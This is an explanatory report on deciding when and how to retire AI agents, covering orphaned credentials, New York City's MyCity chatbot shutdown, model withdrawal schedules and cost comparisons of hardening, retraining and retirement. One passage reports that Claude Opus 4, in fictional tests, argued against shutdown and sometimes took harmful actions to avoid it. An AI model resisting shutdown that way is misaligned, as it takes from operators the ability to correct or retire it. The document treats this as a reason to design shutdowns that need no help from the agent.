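When an agent is retired, a person or another system has to do whatever work remains. An agent should usually be retired if its purpose has ended, or if its harm stays above the accepted level after every tested remedy. Retirement may also be justified if the agent has no owner, has a better replacement, costs more than it is worth or relies on a model that has been withdrawn, but these are better reasons to start a review with a deadline.

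### Reasons to retire an agent

An agent that no longer has a purpose is still a risk while it has access. SC Media gives the hypothetical example of an agent set up for a three-month data migration. If the company removes access only when an employee leaves, the agent can keep its database access indefinitely. SC Media recommends removing access when the project or the business need ends. It can be hard to tell whether the need has ended, because another team may have started using the agent's output even if the team that asked for the agent has finished with it.

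An operator is justified in retiring an agent if the harm it causes exceeds a level the operator wrote down beforehand and no tested remedy has brought the harm below that level. An operator that doesn't test remedies first may retire an agent it could have made safe by removing one permission. But somebody can always propose another remedy, so the operator also needs to limit the number of attempts or the time spent on them. The manufacturer could allow two attempts or 60 days, whichever ends first, and keep the agent suspended during that period.

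One objection to retiring an agent is that its replacement may do more harm. If the invoice agent makes three duplicate payments a month and the clerks used to make five, retiring it will probably increase duplicate payments. This is a good reason to keep the agent when its errors are similar in kind to the clerks' errors, but a weaker one if it can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone notices, as it might after accepting a false bank account.

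If an agent has no owner, nobody reads its alarms or decides on repairs. But it may still do essential work, and appointing an owner takes much less effort than replacing the agent. If the owner of the invoice agent leaves, the head of finance could have two weeks to name another. If nobody has been named by then, suspending the agent would protect the company's money and probably reveal who relies on it. If still nobody will take responsibility, the company should retire it.

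A better replacement doesn't always justify retiring an agent, because often only the model is better and swapping it into the existing agent is enough. A new agent may also lack rules that the old one has accumulated in its memory, and this gap won't show up in general test scores. The manufacturer should therefore keep the old agent until the new one has handled a full cycle of work, including a month-end.

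Retiring an agent is justified if it costs more than it is worth, this is likely to continue, and there is a cheaper way to do the work. Money already spent on building the agent shouldn't affect the decision, because retiring the agent won't recover it.

When a developer withdraws a rented model, the agent stops working on a known date unless the operator switches models. The operator has to retire the agent only if no available model passes its tests before then, or if testing would cost more than the agent is worth.

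### Age and low use

Age and low use are easy to measure, but by themselves they are weak evidence that an agent should be retired. A two-year-old agent that passed 92% of last month's checks is a safer choice than a two-month-old agent that nobody has checked. Old agents are more likely to have permissions that people have forgotten about or to run on a model close to withdrawal, but an operator can check for both directly.

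An agent can also be valuable but rarely used. The manufacturer might have one that reconciles supplier balances for the auditors every January. In IT Brew, Bourgault recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before decommissioning it, to test assumptions about what it does. In November, that audit would show no activity from the January agent. An audit of annual work has to cover more than a year. Low use is a good reason to ask the owner whether the agent still has a purpose.

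### Orphaned agents

An agent is orphaned when it remains after its owner has left or its purpose has ended. It may still be running, or it may be idle with working access. Suppose an analyst at the manufacturer builds a small agent that emails buyers about overdue invoices, and gives it a key to the accounting system. When the analyst leaves, the IT department closes the analyst's login but doesn't know about the key. The agent keeps sending emails, and anyone who finds the key can read the company's accounts.

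Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* attributes such gaps to how agents are created. The personnel department knows whom to remove because it hires every employee, but anyone with the right software can create an agent. The article comes from Sprinto, which sells compliance software, and it offers arguments rather than data.

In January 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for non-human identities, which are the accounts and keys that software uses to log in. OWASP ranked improper offboarding first. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* explains that this covers accounts that stay enabled, and keys that stay valid, after an application is retired or its owner leaves. According to The Hacker News (2025), OWASP's rankings reflect how easy a weakness is to exploit, how much damage it can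 do, how common it is and how easy it is to detect.

The ranking is an informed judgement about all software accounts, so it doesn't show that orphaned AI agents cause more breaches than anything else. Orca Security says OWASP asked it and several other security vendors to help with the list, and vendors may gain from warnings about forgotten accounts.

Data on leaked keys support part of the concern. NHI Mgmt Group cites a 2023 investigation of PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, which found 3,938 different passwords and keys in published packages, of which 768, or about one in five, still worked. Publishing a new version of a package, or withdrawing the old one, doesn't remove the exposed key. The investigation shows that people often leave keys active long after they should have revoked them. It can't be used to estimate how many agents are orphaned, because it didn't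 cover agents and some owners may not have known that they had published a key.

### How New York City shut down its chatbot

New York City's shutdown of the chatbot on MyCity, its online portal for city services, is unusually well documented. The chatbot answered questions about city rules but didn't carry out tasks, so it wasn't an agent, and its errors did harm mainly when people followed its advice.

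The city launched the chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it recommended illegal conduct. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and that businesses could refuse cash. A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash.

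In April 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city was keeping the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. Officials added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the questions it would accept. Before the reports, the city's commissioner for small business services had said, while discussing a false answer by an airline's chatbot, that the city could not "lose that kind of trust even one time" (The Markup, 2024). By that standard, the city should have suspended its chatbot at once. Instead, in March 2025, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

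The agency that ran the city's chatbot claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), published on 30 December, the auditors objected that the agency had not divided by the number of questions people asked. Dividing by that number gave weekly accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

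The auditors and the agency also disagreed about complaints. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction among people who gave a rating. The agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. That percentage measures dissatisfaction only if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors' figure may be too high, since annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither side could measure the error rate from these ratings. Someone who knew the city's rules would have had to check a random sample of answers.

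The auditors advised the city to review whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million. They also recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's faults. The agency disagreed with all seven of their recommendations. It had no plans to move the chatbot out of its beta test, which had lasted more than two years.

A month later, in the last week of January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap. He said it was costing around half a million dollars, but acknowledged that saving that amount would not close the gap. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the news reports and proposed the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down. A notice on its web page said that the "beta test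 has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website.

The shutdown came at least 22 months after the city learned about the illegal advice. Mamdani gave poor performance and cost as his reasons, but the evidence of poor performance had been public since 2024. The saving is also uncertain, because The Markup could not establish the chatbot's running costs. It reported that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, close to the mayor's figure. If he was mostly counting that expense, the shutdown saved much less than half a million dollars. A rule written before the launch, such as suspending the chatbot if it gave illegal advice on any of 50 common questions, would have forced a decision in spring 2024.

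One case can't show how often operators shut systems down, and neither can Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission agents by 2027. TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back* at one point describes the forecast as two in five enterprises having to decommission their agents, omitting demotion.

### Retiring the invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer decides in March to retire its invoice agent because most suppliers have switched to structured electronic invoices. Clerks will handle the remaining 1,000 invoices a month.

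The IT department starts by finding everything that depends on the agent. It searches 13 months of run records and the accounting system's access logs, and the agent's owner asks each department. Help Net Security warns that an agent may do work that nobody has listed, such as keeping a customer record current for a renewal system that reads it every Monday. At the manufacturer, the treasurer might have a spreadsheet that uses the agent's payment schedule to predict how much cash the company needs. After the agent is retired, the spreadsheet would still open and show plausible numbers, so the treasurer might not notice that they were old.

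After the search, the manufacturer can stop the agent for one day, with clerks ready to take over, to see whether anyone else complains. This short trial carries little risk if the agent can restart within minutes, though Bourgault warns against shutting something off just to see what happens.

The manufacturer then stops giving the agent new work. From 6 p.m. on 31 March, the mailbox sends incoming invoices to the clerks, and the agent handles only those that arrived earlier. Without an exact cut-off, the manufacturer might pay some invoices twice and others not at all. The IT department also refuses new connections to the agent.

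At the cut-off, 80 invoices are still open. The agent can finish 50 of them within a day. Another 20 are on hold until buyers settle disputes, and a named clerk takes those over. The agent has already scheduled payment of the last ten for later in April. Help Net Security recommends sorting unfinished work by whether someone can undo it, so the clerk checks the ten payments first, while they are still easy to cancel.

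Someone should also check the notes in the agent's memory and copy the correct ones into the accounting system's supplier records. Its notes on which suppliers bill freight separately may be the only written record of those arrangements, and clerks who have never handled these suppliers won't know about them.

On 15 April the IT department revokes the agent's credentials, including its accounting system account, its mailbox access, its key for the rented model and the forgotten access to the subsidiary's accounts. If the agent shares a key with two other programs, the department must first give each of those programs its own key, or revoking the shared one will stop them too. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have a unique key, which avoids this problem.

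Some of an agent's access may depend on a setting in another system. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of an agent that has its account in Microsoft's Entra but can also use Google's cloud, because a setting there makes Google accept Entra's tokens. An IT department that closes only the Entra account may leave that setting in place.

Next, the IT department tests whether the old credentials fail by using each one, from outside the agent, to make a harmless request, such as reading a single purchase order. It repeats the test the next day because some systems keep an open session active until it expires. Help Net Security recommends recording when the operator disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the log shows a mailbox login on 20 April, five days after the revocation, something is still using the agent's access.

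The archive should contain every version of the instructions, tools and guardrails, the name of the model version used for each run, and the records of the agent's decisions. Help Net Security describes a lending agent that a company replaces after 18 months. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. The company then needs the instructions, data and policy from the day of the decision, which may differ from those on the agent's last day.

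Pocknell recommends nearly the opposite, cleaning up an agent's artefacts almost as if it had never existed. The manufacturer can follow both recommendations for different material. It should delete the agent's running software, its live connections and any cached invoices it no longer needs. It should keep the evidence for past payments for as long as it has to keep its accounts, and limit access to the few people who may have to explain the payments. The archive must not contain working keys.

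The clerks then watch for problems through at least one month-end and one quarter-end. They compare the number of invoices received with the number booked, and look for late payments, duplicates and complaints from suppliers. A first week without problems is weak evidence that nothing has broken, because an error in a quarterly report won't appear until the quarter ends.

Until 15 July, the manufacturer can restore the agent from the archive with new credentials, and it should try this once on the test system. If the agent's model will become unavailable sooner, the option to restore the agent ends when the model does, unless a replacement passes the tests. After 15 July, the company keeps only the records. It sets a deadline because an agent left on standby indefinitely could easily become an orphan itself. If the manufacturer had retired the agent because it was dangerous, the fallback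 should be to have clerks do the work by hand.

In an emergency, such as when the agent has paid a forged account, the IT department reverses the usual order and revokes the agent's access before looking for dependent systems. This may delay a month-end report, but that does less harm than a second forged payment. The same order applies where the EU AI Act requires an operator to suspend a high-risk system.

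### When a developer withdraws a model

Developers usually announce a model's retirement in advance, but operators may get only two or three months' notice. The table gives recent examples from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's schedule.

| Model | Notice | End of service | Days between | Developer's stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 60 days |
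| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 3 months |

Anthropic gave customers 60 to 62 days' notice of all the withdrawals it announced and dated in 2026, down from about six months in the first half of 2025. Sixty days is tight for the manufacturer, because a two-week shadow run and a three-week canary release would leave about three and a half weeks to choose a model, adjust the instructions and run the regression test.

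An operator can start testing replacements earlier because Anthropic also publishes tentative dates before which it doesn't expect to retire its current models. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. The manufacturer could start testing two months before then.

In October, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o in its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models). The notice period was half the six-month minimum that OpenAI's *Deprecations* already stated in August. The policy allows faster withdrawal for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule lists no reason for this one. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". An operator should therefore have a plan for a withdrawal sooner than the developer's policy suggests. OpenAI may also withdraw preview models with about two weeks'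 notice, and it advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can move quickly.

Fine-tuning doesn't protect a model from withdrawal. OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform. If the base model were withdrawn after that date, a manufacturer that had spent €9,000 on fine-tuning would lose the result and couldn't use the platform to fine-tune a newer model.

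Developers withdraw parts of the harness too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, and for the service that stored customers' reusable prompts. It planned to shut down its evaluation service, already read-only, the same day. An operator that kept its instructions and tests only in those services needed to move them before it could safely change anything else.

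The dates can also differ between suppliers of the same model. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, and Google does the same for those it manages. In February 2026, a Microsoft cloud customer asked whether a retirement notice for 31 March applied to Microsoft's service, saying the model had to be replaced "before my prod goes down" (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). Operators should check the schedule of the company that runs their model.

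### GPT-4o's removal, return and withdrawal

A developer can badly misjudge how much its users depend on a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Thousands of users reportedly objected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers and watch how much they used it. By 12 August it was back for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

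On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some users needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since added more personality options and better support for creative work to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

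The 0.1% figure makes demand look smaller than it was. If it is a share of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, it represents 500,000 people. If the total includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among users who could was higher. OpenAI's argument that newer models could do the same work was more relevant, but some users disputed that too.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs, their own configured versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs on retired models move automatically to the closest newer one. This keeps them running, but on a model the operator may not have tested. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after most users lost GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the models OpenAI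 had improved in response to GPT-4o's users.

OpenAI withdrew models from its API on a different timetable. VentureBeat reported that the company gave developers about three months' notice before ending one chat version of GPT-4o in February 2026. The main versions remained available ahead of the January 2027 shutdown.

### Anthropic's commitments to preserve models

Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. In November 2025, its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* set out measures to reduce the disadvantages of retiring them. The company will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as it exists. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences the model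 expresses about future models, and store the results in a report.

Anthropic gives four reasons to be cautious about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers need old models for comparison. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly favoured ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

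The test scenarios don't show that an invoice agent would resist retirement, but they do support making sure the IT department can revoke an agent's access without relying on the agent for any part of the shutdown. This precaution takes little effort.

Anthropic has not promised to act on models' responses in the interviews. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published guidance for users.

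Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model in Anthropic's chat product and that developers can request API access. Anthropic chose this model because users and researchers found it unusually interesting. It also gave the model a place to publish essays, but did not promise to do the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the original commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other developers, but wanted practical ways to keep older models accessible.

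Anthropic keeps the weights of a retired model, but requests to the model normally fail, and the manufacturer can't run the weights itself. The manufacturer therefore can't return to the old model, or rerun an old invoice on it to explain a disputed payment, so it has to save the evidence while the agent is still in service.

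## How can the options be compared in one decision?

An operator with one budget often has to choose between hardening, retraining and retiring an agent. Two proposals from 2026 contain explicit rules for acting on evidence, but neither accounts for the cost of the alternatives. The operator also needs to estimate what each option is worth.

### A registry that promotes and demotes agents

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a company registry in which test scores determine every agent's status. Agents search the registry to find other agents to work with, so an agent that loses its status should also stop receiving work from them.

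| Status | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|
| Draft | Somebody registers the agent, or a published agent fails critically, for example through a data breach |
| Approved | The agent passes all the required tests |
| Published (does live work) | It keeps passing over several rounds, and a person signs off |
| Deprecated (due for retirement) | A score falls below its threshold, a newer version passes, or the agent fails an overdue retest |
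| Retired | The grace period is over, users have moved elsewhere and no work arrives |

To pass, an agent must score at least 0.80 for faithfulness (keeping to the information it was given), 0.90 for correctness, 0.90 for tool use and 0.70 for helpfulness. It must also respond within 15 seconds and produce harmful results in less than 5% of cases. The registry triggers a retest when the last test is more than seven days old. A deprecated agent is retired after 30 days, although Kang and Wang mention that period only in a hypothetical case.

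An operator could copy these numbers, which it can't do with most guides and standards. But Kang and Wang don't explain why they chose them, and they tested the system on only six agents, all for personnel and compliance questions. Each agent answered five questions in the first check, and an agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time.

One agent scored 0.80 for correctness in that check, below the 0.90 threshold, but the results list it as passing. Kang and Wang tested the seven-day rule by backdating records and only simulated a demotion. They describe the work as a validation of the design, without statistically significant results.

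The harm limit is far too loose for an agent that pays suppliers. At 10,000 invoices a month, it would allow almost 500 harmful runs. Five clean answers can't even show that an agent meets this limit, because they rule out only harm rates above about 45%.

Kang and Wang calculate that testing costs only $2.10 a month per agent because a model grades the answers. But that covers 20 answers a month, while the manufacturer's clerk checks 324 invoices for €1,080.

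The registry also responds to most failures the same way. If the invoice agent's correctness fell to 0.85, the registry would deprecate it whether the cause was an outdated instruction or a weak model. Someone would still have to find the fault and choose a remedy.

### An escalation rule for mobile networks

Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, do put remedies in order. They propose that a language model supervise the small machine-learning models that control radio equipment in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. A statistical test compares each small model's current inputs and outputs with those from its training. If they differ for long enough, the system goes through four steps:

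1. Recalibrate how the model scales its inputs.
2. Fine-tune the model on recent data.
3. If a limited number of attempts fail, replace it with the most suitable registered alternative.
4. If there is no alternative, fall back on fixed rules.

People make the final decision on replacements. Ghassemi and colleagues tested the procedure in an emulation on one workstation. They introduced drift, and the system moved in steps from recalibration to replacement. They left the drift threshold and the length of the monitoring period for a later study in a real network, and they didn't measure how often the procedure would choose the best remedy.

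For the invoice agent, the corresponding steps might be to edit the instructions, swap the model, retrain, and then return the work to clerks. Swapping comes before retraining here because a company that rents its model can switch to another faster than it can train one. The manufacturer should start the process when failures increase among checked invoices, rather than whenever the data changes, since such changes often do no harm.

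This order suits wrong bookings. After a payment to a forged account, the last step, giving the work to clerks, should come first.

### What each option is worth

A fixed order of remedies also ignores how much each one costs and how long the agent will remain in use. The manufacturer can include both by estimating the value of each option over the same period:

value = tasks × (p·b − (1 − p)·c − h·L − m) − K

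Here p is the share of tasks the agent handles successfully, b is the benefit of a success and c is the cost of an ordinary failure. Serious incidents occur at a rate of h per task, and each causes a loss of L. The running cost per task is m, and K is the one-off cost of making the change.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares language models in a similar way, by putting a dollar price on errors, delays and unanswered questions and adding these to the model's fees. The formula here also includes rare incidents and one-off costs, which matter more when an operator is changing an existing agent.

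All the figures in this example are invented. The agent handles 120,000 invoices a year. A success saves 4.5 minutes of a clerk's time, worth €3. A failure costs €8, with €5 for the repair and €3 for late fees and complaints. A serious incident, such as a payment to a fraudster, costs €50,000.

| Option | p | h | m | K | Value over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent as it is | 0.88 | 0.00002 | €0.40 | €0 | €33,600 |
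| Harden | 0.87 | 0.000004 | €0.70 | €20,000 | €60,400 |
| Retrain | 0.94 | 0.00002 | €0.40 | €60,000 | €52,800 |
| Harden and retrain | 0.93 | 0.000004 | €0.70 | €80,000 | €79,600 |
| Retire | – | – | – | €10,000 | €14,000 |

The current agent brings in an average of 0.88 × €3 = €2.64 per invoice. Ordinary failures cost 0.12 × €8 = €0.96, serious incidents cost 0.00002 × €50,000 = €1, and running the agent costs €0.40. That leaves €0.28 per invoice, or €33,600 a year.

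Hardening cuts serious incidents by 80%, which saves €0.80 per invoice, but reviews and filters add €0.30. It also lowers the success rate by one percentage point because the new controls block some valid work. Retraining raises the success rate by six percentage points. Each point is worth €13,200 a year, so the gain is €79,200, which exceeds the cost of €60,000. That cost is far above the €9,000 for a round of fine-tuning because it includes all the tests and the move to an open model that the company can train.

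If the manufacturer retires the agent, the old process with clerks is worth €0.20 per invoice after all its costs, or €24,000 a year before subtracting the €10,000 shutdown cost. A model swap can be valued with the same formula, using its own success rate, running cost and one-off cost.

Doing both is the best choice here, and its value equals the value of keeping the agent plus the separate gains from the two remedies. The gains can be added because the example assumes that the remedies don't affect each other. In practice, retraining could make an agent more likely to break rules, so the manufacturer would have to measure the incident rate again afterwards.

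### When the best choice changes

The serious-incident rate is the least certain input. A rate of 0.00002 means 2.4 incidents a year, but three months without an incident doesn't rule out a rate of 0.0001, or 12 a year. The table shows the calculation repeated with the higher rate, and then with the original rate but only three months of use left.

| Option | One year, h = 0.00002 | One year, h = 0.0001 | Three months, h = 0.00002 |
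|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | €33,600 | −€446,400 | €8,400 |
| Harden | €60,400 | −€35,600 | €100 |
| Retrain | €52,800 | −€427,200 | −€31,800 |
| Harden and retrain | €79,600 | −€16,400 | −€40,100 |
| Retire | €14,000 | €14,000 | −€4,000 |

At the higher rate, retirement is the only option that doesn't lose money. Over one year, retraining alone is best if the unhardened agent would cause fewer than about 1.7 incidents a year. Retraining and hardening together is best between 1.7 and nine, and retirement is best above nine. The manufacturer therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the rate falls in.

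A longer period can reverse the result because some costs are one-off. Even at 12 incidents a year for the unhardened agent, after about 21 months hardening and retraining together become better than retirement. That calculation is useful only if the model will still be available and suppliers will still send invoices that need an agent.

With three months of use left, most remedies would cost more than they save, so keeping the agent is best. At the lower incident rate, keeping it is best for up to about five months of use, hardening is best for five to nine months, and doing both is best for longer periods. Regol and colleagues similarly combine the cost of retraining with a model's average performance over a chosen period.

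In the three-month case, hardening would still be worthwhile if the controls cost less than €11,700, and withdrawing a single permission may cost almost nothing.

The result also assumes that the manufacturer can avoid the €10,000 shutdown cost by keeping the agent. If it will have to pay this cost in three months anyway, retiring the agent now is worth €6,000, close to the €8,400 for keeping it. Counting the €3,240 cost of three months of the clerk's checks would then make retirement the better choice. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends including human oversight, failure repair, integration and maintenance when calculating an agent's return.

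### The risk behind an average

Keeping the agent would earn the manufacturer an average profit of €33,600, but with a serious chance of a loss. The agent causes an average of 2.4 incidents a year, and the manufacturer would lose money if it caused four or more. If incidents occur independently, the chance of that is about 22%. After hardening and retraining, the chance of a loss in the first year is only about 1%. The true risk could be higher, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will probably use it again.

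*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a model of whether security teams should use language models to investigate alerts. The model draws the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, calculates the return and repeats this many times to estimate the probability of profit and the possible losses. Most of the arrangements examined were unprofitable. The profitable ones used accurate rented models, had low one-off costs and involved little uncertainty.

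Casoria and colleagues found that the cost of errors mattered less than the model's accuracy and how much work it could do alone. Zellinger and Thomson concluded that errors are likely to cost far more than running the model, so companies should usually choose the most capable model.

The difference comes partly from how each defines the cost of an error. Casoria and colleagues assume that the finished work is as good as a person's, so an error mainly adds time for checking and redoing the task. Zellinger and Thomson's price can also include the damage from an error that nobody catches. The invoice agent makes both kinds of error, so the formula separates c from L.

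### Which data are worth paying for

Better data are valuable only if they could change the decision. The hardened agent is expected to cost €0.70 per invoice, and doing both would remain the best option up to about €0.92, so a precise estimate of the running cost isn't worth much effort.

How well the controls work matters more. If they stopped half of the serious incidents instead of 80%, doing both would be worth €43,600, less than the €52,800 from retraining alone. The manufacturer can test its controls with forged invoices on a copy of the accounting system before it pays for the rest of the project.

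The manufacturer can also calculate the most it should pay to learn the true incident rate. Suppose it estimates a 75% chance that the rate is 0.00002 and a 25% chance that it is 0.0001. Without more information, retraining and hardening the agent is still the best option, with an average value of €55,600. If the manufacturer could learn the rate first, it would retrain and harden the agent at the lower rate and retire it at the higher one, for an average of €63,200. Learning the rate is therefore worth at most the difference, €7,600.

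Waiting could provide part of that answer. Four months without an incident would rule out, with 95% confidence, nearly all the incident rates at which retirement is the best option over one year. But if the rate were 0.0001, each month of running the unhardened agent would cost an average of €50,000 in incidents, far more than the information is worth. While it investigates, the manufacturer should limit the agent's payments.

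*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) recommends retraining a model when the probability that conditions have changed is greater than the cost of retraining divided by the cost of continuing with an outdated model. Katz, who leads financial forecasting at Airbnb, developed the rule for forecasting models, but it also works for an agent if the probability used is that retraining would fix the fault.

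For the invoice agent, the rule gives €60,000 ÷ €79,200, or about 76%. If the manufacturer sees only a 60% chance that retraining will gain the six points, and otherwise expects no gain, it should harden the agent without retraining it.

A small trial might change that decision. If the manufacturer knew beforehand whether retraining would work, it would retrain only if the answer was yes, and would then gain €19,200 after costs. Retraining has a 60% chance of working, so knowing beforehand is worth €11,520 on average. A €5,000 trial on a sample of invoices would therefore be worth buying if its result were reliable, though a less reliable trial would be worth less.

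Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes, and using any changes to find where better measurement would help. At a 60% chance of success, retraining would be worthwhile if its cost were halved to €30,000, so the manufacturer should get a firm quote before rejecting it.

Some data are available only if the operator starts collecting them early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that an organisation may be unable to recover information about failures and exposure (how often the system faced a situation in which it could fail) after a system is in use. If the manufacturer records three blocked attempts to change bank details but not how many invoices asked for such a change, it can't calculate how often those requests led to a blocked attempt.

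### Harms that money measures badly

The formula includes only the harms that somebody has priced, and the price may not reflect the losses of the people who suffer them. For example, Zellinger and Thomson price a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payment of about $500,000 by the estimated chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. They introduce the price as about $1,000, but their calculation gives $333.

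Both figures measure what an error costs the doctor or insurer, so they exclude the harm to a patient who becomes seriously ill but never sues. The manufacturer's €8 for a failed invoice likewise includes its own late fees but not the harm to a self-employed electrician who can't pay rent because the agent put an invoice on hold.

Even the operator's own losses can be hard to estimate. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found significant gaps in standard insurance policies' cover for losses from generative AI. If the manufacturer's insurer refused to pay after an incident that also led to a lawsuit, the loss could be well above €50,000. Retirement would become the best option over one year if the loss reached about €187,000 per incident.

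Katz acknowledges that a cost comparison can't settle a dispute when the harm is diffuse or people disagree about its size. The comparison can still show what each side has to believe. For example, a manager who wants to keep the unhardened agent for another year has to believe that it will cause few incidents or that each will do little harm.

For some harms, the operator should set a limit before it compares values. The manufacturer could reject any option expected to lead to more than one fraudulent payment a year. That would rule out keeping or retraining the agent without new controls, since both have an expected rate of 2.4 a year. With three months of use left, keeping the agent unchanged would have the best calculated value, but the limit would still rule it out, so the manufacturer would have to find cheaper controls or retire the agent early.

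The law can impose such a limit. An operator that has to suspend a high-risk system under the EU AI Act can't keep running it just because the expected profit is higher. For an agent that ranks job applicants, the operator should also check the harm to each group separately. An agent with a low average error rate could still reject qualified older applicants much more often than qualified younger ones.

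### Separate thresholds for suspending and resuming

An operator that uses the same threshold for suspending and resuming an agent may react mostly to chance. Suppose the manufacturer stops its agent from scheduling payments whenever the clerk's monthly sample shows a success rate below 90%, and lets it resume at 90% or above. While suspended, the agent still proposes bookings that the clerk can check. If its true success rate is exactly 90%, the monthly results will fall on either side of the threshold about equally often, and the agent's status will change about six times a year.

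The manufacturer could instead stop payments below 88% and restore them only at 92% or above. The same agent would then change status in about one month in nine. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which agents reverse a decision only if the improvement exceeds a set margin.

A wide gap can also prolong a mistaken suspension. If an unlucky sample puts the agent's measured success rate below 88%, the agent has about an even chance of still being suspended six months later, even though its true success rate never changed. The clerks would do the payments by hand until it was reinstated.

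The operator can also reduce an agent's authority faster than they restore it. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in a simulation with six levels of authority. A score combines estimates of trust, stability and risk. If it drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the system immediately reduces the agent's authority to the level that matches the new score. To rise one level, the agent needs three consecutive scores clearly above the limit of its current level.

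When performance collapsed suddenly, this rule responded at once, while a rule that required three readings to raise or lower authority took two steps longer. But when the same decline was spread over 10 or 20 steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger the faster rule, so it never reduced the agent's authority. Over a 20-step decline, agents under the faster rule had more authority than their scores justified for about 16 steps, compared with 10 under the slower rule.

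Shihab and colleagues suggest combining a rule that responds to sudden drops with one that responds to low scores, but they haven't tested the combination. Their results come from artificial scores, not a real agent's, so they show how each rule behaves but not how much harm it would prevent.

The manufacturer could use the same combination. It would suspend payments immediately after one payment to an unlisted account, and use the clerk's running score of failures to catch a slow decline. After a fraudulent payment, a good month of bookings shouldn't be enough to resume payments, because it doesn't show that the company has fixed the fault that allowed the fraud.

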